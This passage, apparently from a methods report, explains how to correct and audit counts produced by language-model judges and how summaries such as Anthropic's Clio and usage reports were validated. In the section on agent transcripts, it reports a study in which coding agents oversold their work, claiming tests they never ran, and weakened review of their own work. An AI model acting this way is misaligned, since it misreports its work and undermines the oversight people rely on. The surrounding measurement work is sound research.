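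Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the misclassification correction, because it still works when the reference labels come from a collection with a different prevalence. Suppose the company reuses 400 labelled conversations from an earlier project in which half asked for medical advice. The judge's false marks and misses cancel out in that collection, so its average error is zero and PPI leaves the estimate at 30%. Tuned PPI is further off, at 34%. The misclassification correction still gives 25%, because it uses only the judge's separate error rates for conversations that asked for medical advice and those that didn't.

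This advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates in both collections, which may not be the case. If the earlier project collected difficult conversations, the judge probably made more errors on them. A checker who has the dataset can avoid this problem by having people label new items drawn from it at random, and should then use tuned PPI. The misclassification correction is for cases where the only available labels come from elsewhere.

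Selecting labels at random isn't enough if the same labels are used both to train the model and to measure its errors. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn against this "double-dipping" in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. In their example, on house prices predicted from satellite images, it made the intervals too narrow. The same can happen if someone tries many prompts for a judge and keeps the one that agrees best with the 400 labels. Its measured error will then be too small, for the same reason that the best of sixty descriptions looks too good. The company should choose the prompt on one set of labels and correct with another. If labels are missing for a reason, such as people skipping the conversations they find hard to judge, every method gives a biased estimate, including using the labels alone.

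### When the judge doesn't help

The same judge can be useful for a common property and harmful for a rare one. This table gives the margin of error in percentage points with 400 random reference labels, when both of the judge's rates are 90%:

| Method | True prevalence 25% | True prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels alone | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Misclassification correction | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| PPI | 3.1 | 3.0 |
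| Tuned PPI | 2.8 | 1.3 |

At a prevalence of 2%, the judge marks 11.6% of the conversations, and most of those marks are wrong. Its errors vary much more between conversations than the true labels do, so subtracting them adds noise. Ordinary PPI would give an interval more than twice as wide as the one obtained by ignoring the model's labels.

Song and colleagues give the condition for ordinary PPI to beat using the labels alone when only a small part of the dataset has reference labels. For yes-or-no judgments, the prevalence among marked items must exceed the prevalence among unmarked items by more than 50 percentage points. The difference is 71 points in the first column and 15 in the second. With both rates at 90%, ordinary PPI stops helping at a prevalence of about 10%.

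The misclassification correction needs a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues derive a formula which implies that a judge with both rates at 90% improves on using the same number of human labels alone only if the prevalence is between 17% and 83%. A judge with both rates below about 85% never improves on them. None of the seven judges they tried on human votes between chatbots was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

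In large samples, tuned PPI is never worse than the labels alone, because it can set $\lambda$ near zero when the judge is useless. But $\lambda$ has to be estimated from the same labels, and in a small sample this can add more error than the judge removes. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, tuned PPI does at least as well as the labels alone exactly when the correlation between the judge's answers and the reference labels is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of reference labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.05 for 400. It differs for yes-or-no labels, but with 400 labels the correlations in the table's two columns, 0.76 and 0.35, are well above 0.05.

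A judge can also be good on some items and bad on others. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) construct a case in which a model's predictions rise with the truth for half the items and fall with it for the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so tuned PPI gives the predictions no weight, even though they are informative within each half. Xu and Sun propose using the predictions only in the region where they help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimation and lets them differ between kinds of output.

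### The limit on label savings

A better estimator can't make up for a poor judge. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when model labels are plentiful, the number of reference labels needed falls by a share of at most $R^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's answers and the reference labels:

$$\frac{\text{labels needed with the judge}}{\text{labels needed without it}} \approx 1 - R^2.$$

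For estimating a prevalence, this is the best that any method can do in large samples with these predictions and randomly chosen labels. In the worked example $R^2$ is 57%, so about 171 reference labels plus the judge are worth as much as 400 without it. For other judges and prevalences, the largest possible savings are:

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 25% | Prevalence 2% |
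|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 30% | 4% |
| 90% | 64% | 57% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 76% | 25% |
| 99% | 96% | 95% | 66% |

A judge that is right 95% of the time saves human raters only a quarter of their work when the property occurs in 2% of items. A judge that gives a graded score instead of a yes or no may have a higher $R^2$ and save more.

### A false gap from unequal errors

Comparisons between datasets add a danger that no overall accuracy figure can reveal. Suppose 10% of the conversations with each of two chatbots ask for medical advice, and the judge catches all of them. Chatbot B adds a health disclaimer to many ordinary replies, and the disclaimers sometimes mislead the judge. As a result, it wrongly marks 15% of chatbot B's other conversations but only 5% of chatbot A's. It marks

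$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 14.5\%$$

of A's conversations and

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 23.5\%$$

of B's. The judge is right 91% of the time overall, and it reports a 9-point gap where none exists. No significance test on the judge's labels can catch this, and hiding the chatbots' names from the judge wouldn't help either, because the disclaimers are in the text.

In general, the judge's net error in a dataset is its false marks minus its misses:

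$$b = (1-q_0)(1-\theta) - (1-q_1)\theta.$$

The measured gap equals the true gap plus the difference between the two datasets' values of $b$. Here $b$ is 13.5 points for B and 4.5 for A, so each dataset needs its own correction. A single correction for the pooled conversations would subtract 9 points from both shares and leave the error in the gap unchanged. With 400 reference labels from each chatbot's conversations, separate tuned PPI estimates give the gap a margin of about 2.9 points, which is small enough to reveal the error.

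*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) audits this problem. Six language models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. Some prompts neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it to answer. An automatic scorer used fixed rules, and a language model for ambiguous cases, to decide whether each answer made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the scorer had an $F_1$ of 0.916.

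The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that the scorer wrongly marked, ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) under one prompt condition to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. A test of whether the true rates were all equal gave a p-value of 0.105, so chance could explain the spread. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates would take about 292 acceptable answers from each condition.

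A more direct check compared the prompts on the same 300 combinations of model and question. A prompt that only expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral prompt according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. The scorer therefore overstated the difference by 7 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. This is better evidence than the false-positive rates that the scorer's errors differed between prompts. Two other comparisons had the same direction under the reference labels, though one difference shrank from 11.3 to 7 points.

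Crayton also tried the misclassification correction on the comparison that had shrunk to 7 points, using 48 reference labels for each prompt. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so the correction was useless with so few labels.

A judge's measured quality also depends on the items used to measure it. *Precision* is the share of marked items that really have the property. The judge in the worked example has a precision of 75%, which would rise to 90% in a sample where half the conversations ask for medical advice and fall to 16% in one where only 2% do. With the neutral prompt, Crayton's scorer had a precision of 67% in a sample deliberately filled with difficult cases and 96% in the balanced sample. With a prompt that appealed to authority, the figures were 63% and 97%. An audit of difficult cases is good for finding failures, but its error rates can't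 be used to correct a count for the whole dataset.

All of Crayton's reference labels come from a language model, Mistral Large 3. A second model agreed with it on 95% of 1,200 labels, but two models can make the same mistake. The audit shows that the amount of disagreement between the scorer and another model varies with the prompt, but it can't show which of them a person would agree with.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

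Social scientists often use model labels to test claims about differences between groups of texts, such as that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. ("Hacking" refers to p-hacking, varying an analysis until the result is significant.) They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and various prompts, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the reference labels supported.

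The most capable models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology, and it was unrelated to how well human raters agreed. Wording the prompt carefully made very little difference.

The error rate approached 70% for hypotheses whose reference p-value was close to 0.05, but the reference conclusion is itself fragile in those cases because a few different human labels could have reversed it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling errors. Higher accuracy reduced the risk in this study but didn't remove it, as one would expect if the remaining errors fall unequally on the groups being compared.

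By choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts to get a desired result, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses for which the reference labels showed none. They could also reverse the direction of 68% of the real effects. Each choice would look reasonable in a published paper. Anyone checking a description should therefore settle on the judge, its prompt and the wording of the claim before seeing any results.

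Human labels were the best protection against false findings. With just 100 of them and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction raised it to 30–40%. Statistical corrections brought it down to the intended level, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. The corrected intervals are wide because a few human labels can't establish much. In the example of the two chatbots, even 400 labels for each leave a margin of 2.9 points, so the check would usually miss a real gap of 2 points.

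### Choosing which items people label

The limit on label savings assumes that people label randomly chosen items, and a checker can do better by using the judge to help choose them. In the worked example, a marked conversation has a 75% chance of asking for medical advice and an unmarked one has a 3.6% chance, so a person's answer is much harder to predict for marked conversations. A random sample of 400 contains about 120 marked and 280 unmarked conversations. Neyman allocation, the rule for dividing a stratified sample, takes 200 of each instead, which narrows the margin of error from 2.8 points to 2.5.

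Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed a method that makes this choice as the items arrive. For each new item:

1. One or more model judges give their answers.
2. The program uses the human labels collected so far to estimate how uncertain a person's answer would be. It sets the chance of a human audit in proportion to this uncertainty, but never below a fixed minimum.
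3. It decides at random, with that chance, whether to ask a person.
4. It updates the interval, giving a human label obtained with chance $\pi$ a weight of $1/\pi$.

The weights cancel the uneven selection, as in importance sampling. If the judges are biased or badly calibrated, the interval is wider but still valid.

The interval is valid after every label, so the checker can look at it each time and stop once it is narrow enough. This follows from the same betting argument as e-values. Each possible prevalence has a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets against it. The 95% interval contains every value whose bettor has not yet reached 20 dollars. The bettor against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the interval has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true value.

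On human votes between chatbots, the method needed about 870 human labels on average for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best earlier method. It needs this many because it lets the checker stop at any time. A checker who fixes the number of labels in advance needs at most 385 random labels for a 95% interval of that width, even without a judge. The guarantee is for the average human label, and it assumes that the items keep coming from the same source. If the users or the chatbot change during labeling, there is no longer a single prevalence to estimate.

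### Database engines that count with models

Database researchers have built similar sampling methods into systems that answer questions about text. The intervals from these systems look like the ones above, but they usually estimate the answer a model would give.

OLLA, the system that gives running estimates while a language model works through the texts, is one example. Its intervals shrink around the result the model would give if it labelled every text. On two of the datasets that Hui and colleagues used, the models' labels matched the datasets' own labels 84% to 95% of the time, so an estimated share could be several percentage points off even when the interval's width reaches zero. OLLA did come within 1% of the answer from the reference labels, but that test measured the average number of "likes" or views of news articles. The researchers had added these numbers artificially, so putting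 an article in the wrong category may hardly have affected the average. Estimating the share of articles in each category would be a harder test.

BARGAIN (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025, *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*) labels or filters records instead of estimating a count. An inexpensive model handles the records where its confidence is above a threshold, and an expensive model handles the rest. BARGAIN uses a sample to choose the threshold so that, for example, at least 90% of the final labels match those the expensive model would have given, with a stated chance of failure. An earlier system, SUPG, relied on the bell-curve approximation and in some cases missed its target more than 75% of the time, although the permitted failure rate was 10%.

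BARGAIN guarantees a level of agreement with the expensive model. At 90% agreement, its labels can differ from that model's on 2,000 of 20,000 conversations. If all the differences went in the same direction, a count of the labels would be off by 10 percentage points even if the expensive model never made a mistake. Zeighami and colleagues also prove that when true cases are few, no method can both guarantee finding a given share of them and avoid returning many false ones. Lawyers face the same difficulty with the documents their search did not retrieve.

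SignalCount (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) is a commercial system that answers questions such as how many patients stopped taking a drug because it didn't work. It first counts exactly how many records pass the ordinary filters, such as age and diagnosis, then scores a random sample of at most 1,000 of them with a fast classifier. A table based on past decisions converts each score into the probability that the company's slower model judge would count that record as a match. The system multiplies the average probability by the number of records that passed the filters to get its estimate. It returns 99% of answers in under four seconds.

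For customers whose data were not used to set the interval widths, the 90% interval contained the model judge's count in 92% of estimates. But the estimates were about 15% too high in total. The table is nearly right on average over all records and questions but wrong for particular questions, much as a scorer can be accurate overall but biased under one prompt. The 92% is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for each one. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues state that the target is the model judge's count and that they did not study how well the judge agrees with independent labels.

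| Method | What it gives | What its guarantee is relative to |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification correction and PPI | A prevalence or gap | The reference labels, which may be human |
| Crayton's audit | The scorer's error in a comparison | Another language model's labels |
| Adaptive auditing by Gao and colleagues | A prevalence, with an interval valid at any time | Human labels |
| OLLA | Running averages and shares | The labels of the model that reads the texts |
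| BARGAIN | A label for each record, or a filtered set | The expensive model's labels |
| SignalCount | A count | The company's model judge |

A user of one of the last three systems can add the missing step by having people label a few hundred random records from the same filtered set and then applying PPI. PPI would correct the system's answer and give a confidence interval for the answer people would get by labeling the whole set. It accepts probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers, so SignalCount's scores would work unchanged. Errors in the human labels would remain in the result.

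## Audits of summaries of real collections

A summary usually makes several claims about a collection. The first summaries that researchers checked claim by claim were of product reviews, because a person can read every review in a small set.

### Counting the reviews behind each statement

Earlier evaluations often counted a statement in a summary as faithful if even one review supported it, which proves only that *some* buyers hold the opinion. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, counted how many reviews support each statement. Let $s_k$ be the share of reviews that imply the summary's $k$-th statement. For a summary of $n$ statements, the opinion prevalence is

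$$\frac{\tau_1\rho_1 s_1 + \dots + \tau_n\rho_n s_n}{n}.$$

The factor $\tau_k$ is 0 if the statement follows merely from having bought the product, as "It is a shoe" does for a pair of sneakers. $\rho_k$ is 0 if an earlier statement in the summary already implies this one. Each factor is otherwise 1. Without these factors, a summary could get a high score by stating the obvious or repeating the most popular opinion.

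Malon applied the measure to 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each:

| Summary | Opinion prevalence | Supporting reviews per statement, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people (three sets) | 0.22–0.24 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Random sentences from the reviews (three sets) | 0.18–0.19 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Written by four automatic systems from 2020 and 2021 | 0.18–0.20 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Sentences picked one by one to raise the score | 0.47 | 3.8 |

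A sentence copied from a review has the support of at least that review, so the human summaries did only slightly better than chance. Their low score may partly reflect errors by the model used to decide which reviews implied which statements. Its balanced accuracy against crowdworkers' judgments was 80%. In a larger set of 60 products, the crowdworkers found that sentences from one of the human sets fitted 33% of the reviews, before any discount for trivial or repeated statements. The 0.47 is probably too high, because the search picked sentences that scored well with the same model later used to grade them.

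A high score also doesn't mean a summary is good. If one buyer in eight reports that a charger overheated, mentioning it lowers the average. Malon shows that deleting the least common opinions raises the score, so a system trained on the score alone would learn to leave out rare but serious complaints.

### When reviewers contradict one another

Counting only supporting reviews can hide disagreement. Suppose 11 of 20 critics praise a film's pacing and nine criticise it. "The film is well paced" then has a prevalence of 55%, far higher than a typical human-written statement in Malon's data, but readers wouldn't know from it that nearly half the critics disagreed. The checker can avoid this by recording whether each review supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

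In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) used a model judge on film reviews and found that, for about 40% of films, reviewers gave openly opposing verdicts on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing. They argue that language models tend to smooth over these conflicts and present a false consensus.

In their alternative, a model first extracts each critic's verdict on seven aspects of the film. A fixed rule then finds the combination of verdicts that disagrees least with all the critics, and a language model only puts the result into words. Aghaebe and colleagues report that some strong models, such as GPT-5, could weigh conflicting reviews without this method, while smaller ones did much worse. The method brought weaker models close to stronger ones. It also makes checking easier, because it produces a list of verdicts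 for each review. A person can compare a few of these lists with the reviews and recompute everything that follows.

### How Clio describes conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the five-stage system that Anthropic built to summarise conversations with its model Claude, which are too numerous for anyone to read in full.

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio also records attributes such as the language.
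2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from thousands of narrow topics up to a few dozen broad ones.
5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which can show, for example, where Japanese is unusually common.

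Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. One resulting claim is that web and mobile app development accounts for over 10% of conversations, based on a random sample of a million.

One test of Clio used 19,476 conversations that Claude had written on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio formed narrow clusters by itself and then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, with 18 topics, its accuracy was 84%.

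Clio received the list of topics before the last step, so these figures measure how well it sorts conversations, not whether it would have found the same topics on its own. Tamkin and colleagues also ran it without the list and judged most of the result sensible, but Clio put many of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The test also provides little evidence about rare subjects, because each topic had about a thousand conversations.

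### Checking each stage

Tamkin and colleagues also had people check Clio's output on real conversations. About half of the conversations came from random traffic, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the rest as potentially harmful.

| What people checked | Amount | Accurate, random | Accurate, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 200 conversations | 93% | 98% |
| Titles of clusters | 183 clusters | 99% | 96% |
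| Titles of broader groups | 183 groups | 95% | 99% |

They also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters, and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. If errors in summaries and cluster assignments are independent, about 90% of random conversations have both an accurate summary (93%) and a suitable cluster (97%). The 93% comes from only 100 conversations, so its 95% interval is about 86% to 97%.

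Reading the conversations in a cluster reveals those that don't belong there, but not those that Clio wrongly put elsewhere. If 3% of the conversations under web development are misplaced, and 10% of all real web development conversations are in other clusters, then a reported share of 10% should be 10.8%. The synthetic test measures both kinds of error, but only on conversations that Claude wrote.

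Comparisons between languages can also mislead because, as Tamkin and colleagues warn, several clusters may describe the same behaviour. In Clio's results, elder care is unusually common in Japanese conversations, but other clusters about elder care could have a different mix of languages. To test the claim about the subject as a whole, a checker would have to judge whether random Japanese and non-Japanese conversations discuss elder care.

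Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviours, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Both limits follow from its design. In their cost estimate, an average cluster contains 100 conversations, so ten conversations about something unusual would probably end up in a broader cluster whose title doesn't mention it. To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts when it is used for general analysis. Tamkin and colleagues treat its findings as leads for further investigation, and Anthropic doesn't ban accounts on the basis of clusters alone.

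### Who can draw an item

Someone who doubted the 10% figure for web development could check it to within 5 percentage points by reading at most 385 random conversations, or to within 2 points by reading about 900. However, only a small number of Anthropic's employees may read the conversations, and only for limited purposes, so outsiders cannot sample any.

Outsiders see only Clio's cluster descriptions and can't check them against the conversations, but Anthropic has a good reason for withholding the conversations. According to an automated audit by Tamkin and colleagues, about 10% of raw conversations contain information that could identify a person or a small group, so a random sample of 385 would include nearly 40 of them. Removing these before publishing the rest would bias the sample, because private details are more common in some kinds of conversation, such as requests for help with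 a CV. Clio's conversation summaries reduced the share with private information to 1.5%, and its cluster descriptions reduced it to practically zero.

An independent auditor could read a few hundred random conversations under the same confidentiality rules as employees and publish only the counts. Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company that wrote the summary.

### How usage reports test their classifiers

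In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations, and no researcher read any of them. To measure the classifiers' errors, OpenAI's own annotators instead labelled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

They report agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

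where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Between the model and the annotators' most common answer, kappa was 0.83 for whether a message was about work, 0.56 for its topic and 0.14 for whether the user seemed satisfied.

The report's main trend looks reliable. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, and the classifier's errors could have produced that rise only if they had changed enormously.

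The findings about topics are less certain. The model mostly confused "Seeking Information" with "Practical Guidance", and it used the second label too often. This casts some doubt on the finding that practical guidance is the most common use, but it affects the combined share of the two much less. The model also used "Self-Expression" too rarely, and the report emphasises how small that category is. The validation set is too small to correct for this, because if 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, as the report estimates, its 149 messages would include only about three of them.

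Even the annotators hardly agreed on satisfaction, with an average kappa of 0.20. Chatterji and colleagues therefore compared the model's labels with about 60,000 cases in which users had rated an answer. After a thumbs-up, the model labelled the user's next message satisfied 9.5 times as often as dissatisfied. After a thumbs-down, it used the two labels about equally often, so it recognises satisfaction much better than dissatisfaction.

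The annotators labeled only data from WildChat, whose users may behave differently from ChatGPT's, so the error rates may not carry over to ChatGPT. For example, when Anthropic ran Clio on WildChat, it found that a large share of the requests were to write prompts for an image generator.

Researchers who can read the conversations they study can avoid this problem. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with OpenAI's report, researchers drew about 50 conversations per country from the study's data. One of them labelled the conversations without seeing the model's answers. The model correctly identified whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use in 88% of 194 cases. Accuracy ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India, but with so few conversations the difference could be due to chance. The 88% slightly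 overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers dropped ambiguous cases. The result was weaker for whether users express feelings or views, so the researchers reported the share of such conversations only as a noisy upper bound.

Other studies also use their own data, with mixed results. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), two researchers read 1,882 random messages to develop the categories. GPT-4o then labelled 10,536 messages, and its agreement with human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.75 to 0.91. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.61 among two people and a model, using a multi-rater version of the measure. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which covers about 135,000 conversations, the model averaged 77% accuracy across several tasks. GPT-4o also couldn't process conversations above its length limit, so the results describe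 shorter conversations.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that chatbots weaken people's control over their own lives. A screening step kept 7.35% of the conversations for later stages, and nobody read the raw text. Those stages couldn't count any relevant cases the screen missed among the other 1.39 million. An authorised reader could estimate how many it missed by reading a random sample of the rejected conversations, though the sample would have to be large if such cases are rare.

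### Transcripts of AI agents

Developers also need summaries of what their AI agents do. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, or word fragments. Checking even one transcript is therefore slow.

Docent is Transluce's tool for this job. In an earlier version, an AI assistant helped users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into precise instructions for a model judge. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent. In the current version, users edit a written plan that combines database queries with "reading steps", in which a language model can judge each transcript separately. Because this gives one judgment per transcript, a person can check the resulting count against a random sample.

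*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from Scale AI. Some of its agents read a few transcripts and propose patterns, and others test each pattern on every transcript. The final report gives the prevalence of each finding and lists the transcripts that support it. A program can confirm that these transcripts exist and that the numbers add up, but somebody still has to read the transcripts to check whether the model labelled them correctly.

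One of the report's findings shows that a correct count can be less informative than it looks. On a set of very hard exam questions, 112 runs used Python and got a wrong answer, and 94 of them (84%) had "silent computation failures", in which the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. That high share is unsurprising, because code that runs properly and still leads to a wrong answer will usually contain wrong mathematics. The report adds that 19 runs cross-checked their results and none of those checks caught the mistake. With a sample that small, the exact 95% upper bound is about 15%, so up to that share of future cross-checks could still succeed.

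Manglik and colleagues also tested whether the reports were useful. Experts who used them to improve an agent's software raised its performance by 30 percentage points, compared with 16 points for experts who used reports from the best competing system. This is good evidence that the reports help, though a report with false findings could still lead to good repairs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs "scanners" over transcripts to detect behaviours such as refusals. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* includes a stage for comparing the results with reference labels. The accompanying paper, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), recommends hiding the scanner's output from raters and repeating the validation whenever the model behind the scanner changes. If a scanner only flags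 positive cases, researchers should also read some transcripts that it didn't flag. The paper advises choosing validation cases from every category and including uncertain ones. Researchers have to weight such a sample before using it to correct a count.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In the public part of the data, a model judge found severe overselling, such as reporting tests the agent never ran, in 1.8% of sessions. It found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their own work in 1.9%. The researchers tried the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge marked as severe, and had a second model argue against every severe verdict.

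These checks mainly remove false alarms. At a rate of 1.8%, 100 random sessions contain about two severe cases, too few to show how many the judge misses. The researchers report that omissions were especially hard to catch because finding one requires checking the entire transcript. One user also accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. The 1.9% figure may therefore be right for the sessions studied but a poor guide to what a typical user will see. Much of the data is public, so outsiders can check the labels against the transcripts.

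### Summaries of interviews

Some summaries of interviews are accurate and complete but not very useful. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026) used language models in a study of diabetes care at 12 US health centres. In one task, a model combined researchers' notes on all the centres into summaries of topics such as communication technology. The model included everything in the notes, whether or not it was new or useful. For example, it reported that telehealth use ranged from about 5% to 40% of appointments. The human summary also explained who benefits from telehealth and described a clinic, run by medical assistants, for tests that patients must have in person.

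Ronaghi and colleagues judged the model's summaries unusable as final reports but found its grouping of the notes helpful. In a small trial with two researchers, using the model's output reduced one researcher's time by 30% and the other's by 55%.

In another task, a model described each centre's practices using excerpts from 167 interviews. A program confirmed that every quotation appeared in the transcripts. This check catches invented quotations, but it can't show that a quotation represents a whole centre. With about 14 interviews per centre, the model could turn one nurse's remark into "staff find transport difficult to arrange". To support that sentence, the checker would have to count how many of the roughly 14 people said something similar and how many disagreed.

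The choice of categories can matter more than the accuracy of the counts. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same interviews from one organisation and asked each to invent a set of categories for each of six themes. The models produced 48 sets, which averaged between 15 and 25 categories depending on the model. Each model then applied its own categories three times to 13,166 passages from 668 interviews.

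The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When a model repeated its own work, alpha averaged between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the model. When different models applied the same categories, alpha was about 0.69. Tamme and colleagues had no human analysis for comparison, so they can't say which categories were best. A checker could confirm every count in two of these sets of categories and still get two different accounts of what the interviews were about, so any claim about "the main themes" depends on the model that chose the categories.

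### Measuring what a summary leaves out

Two of these studies report "coverage", but neither measures how much of the important material a summary includes. Tamme and colleagues define it as the share of passages assigned at least one category, including a category for "other relevant" material. Manglik and colleagues pool the findings of all the systems they compare, group similar ones, and count the groups for which a report cites at least one matching transcript, so a pattern that every system missed doesn't lower any system's score. Manglik and colleagues acknowledge that this measure isn't independent and leave it out of their main results.

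A more direct method starts from random items instead of the summary:

1. Decide what counts as important, such as any side effect that worried the patient.
2. Draw random items.
3. Have someone write down the important points in each item before seeing the summary.
4. Count the items with an important point that the summary doesn't mention.
5. Group the missing points, and measure the prevalence of any that recur on a fresh sample.

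Suppose a doctor does this with 200 reports on drug A and finds that 30 contain an important point missing from the summary. Then about 15% of all the reports contain such a point, with an interval from 10% to 20%. If eight of the 30 mention dizziness, the summary has probably missed a side effect that appears in roughly 2% to 8% of all reports. The doctor noticed dizziness only after reading these reports, so the fresh sample serves the same purpose as held-out items.

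Someone who reads the summary before the sample may notice only the points the summary mentions. A small sample can also miss rare cases, since 200 reports will usually contain no example of a side effect that occurs in one report in 1,000.

Vague summaries can score well on this test without being informative. For example, "Patients describe various physical and mental effects" accounts for nearly every report. To detect this, the doctor can check how well a summary of drug B accounts for the same reports on drug A. If drug B's summary covers 80% of them and drug A's own summary covers 85%, most of that coverage comes from statements that would fit almost any drug.

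### True statements that add up to a false impression

Even a summary with accurate counts and good coverage can mislead by giving some points too much space. Suppose 80% of patients on a drug are satisfied, but the summary has one sentence about their satisfaction and eight about different complaints, each of which appears in 2% to 5% of reports. A reader may well conclude that most patients dislike the drug.

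Checking the sentences one at a time will never reveal this problem, so the checker has to test readers. Readers could guess from the summary what share of patients would take the drug again, and the checker could compare their guesses with the share in a random sample of reports. If readers guess 30% and the share in the sample is 80%, the summary is misleading. Having a second group guess without reading the summary would show how much of the error comes from the summary and how much from readers' prior beliefs.

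### Live systems and planted answers

Audits of real collections uncover things that nobody would have thought to plant in a test. Clio once found a cluster in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinating to abuse the service and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues also compared the safety tools' flags with a model's ratings of how worrying each conversation was. In some clusters where the two disagreed, the tools had wrongly flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

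The main fault that people found in Clio's summaries of real conversations was that they left out some of the user's requests when a conversation was long and covered several topics. Clio's synthetic test probably could not have revealed this weakness, because Claude started each test conversation from a prompt on one narrow subject.

Synthetic data with planted answers is still the better way to measure what a system misses, and anyone can inspect it because it contains no private information. But the results can reflect the quality of the synthetic data. Clio did worse on synthetic conversations about harmful subjects, and Tamkin and colleagues suspect this was partly because Claude had been reluctant to write them properly.

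Anthropic could combine the two methods by mixing synthetic conversations into a real sample before running Clio. Outsiders could write the synthetic conversations and look for them in the published clusters without reading anyone's private messages. They would learn how common a behaviour has to be before Clio reports it, but they would still have to trust Anthropic's figure for how many real users ask about web development.
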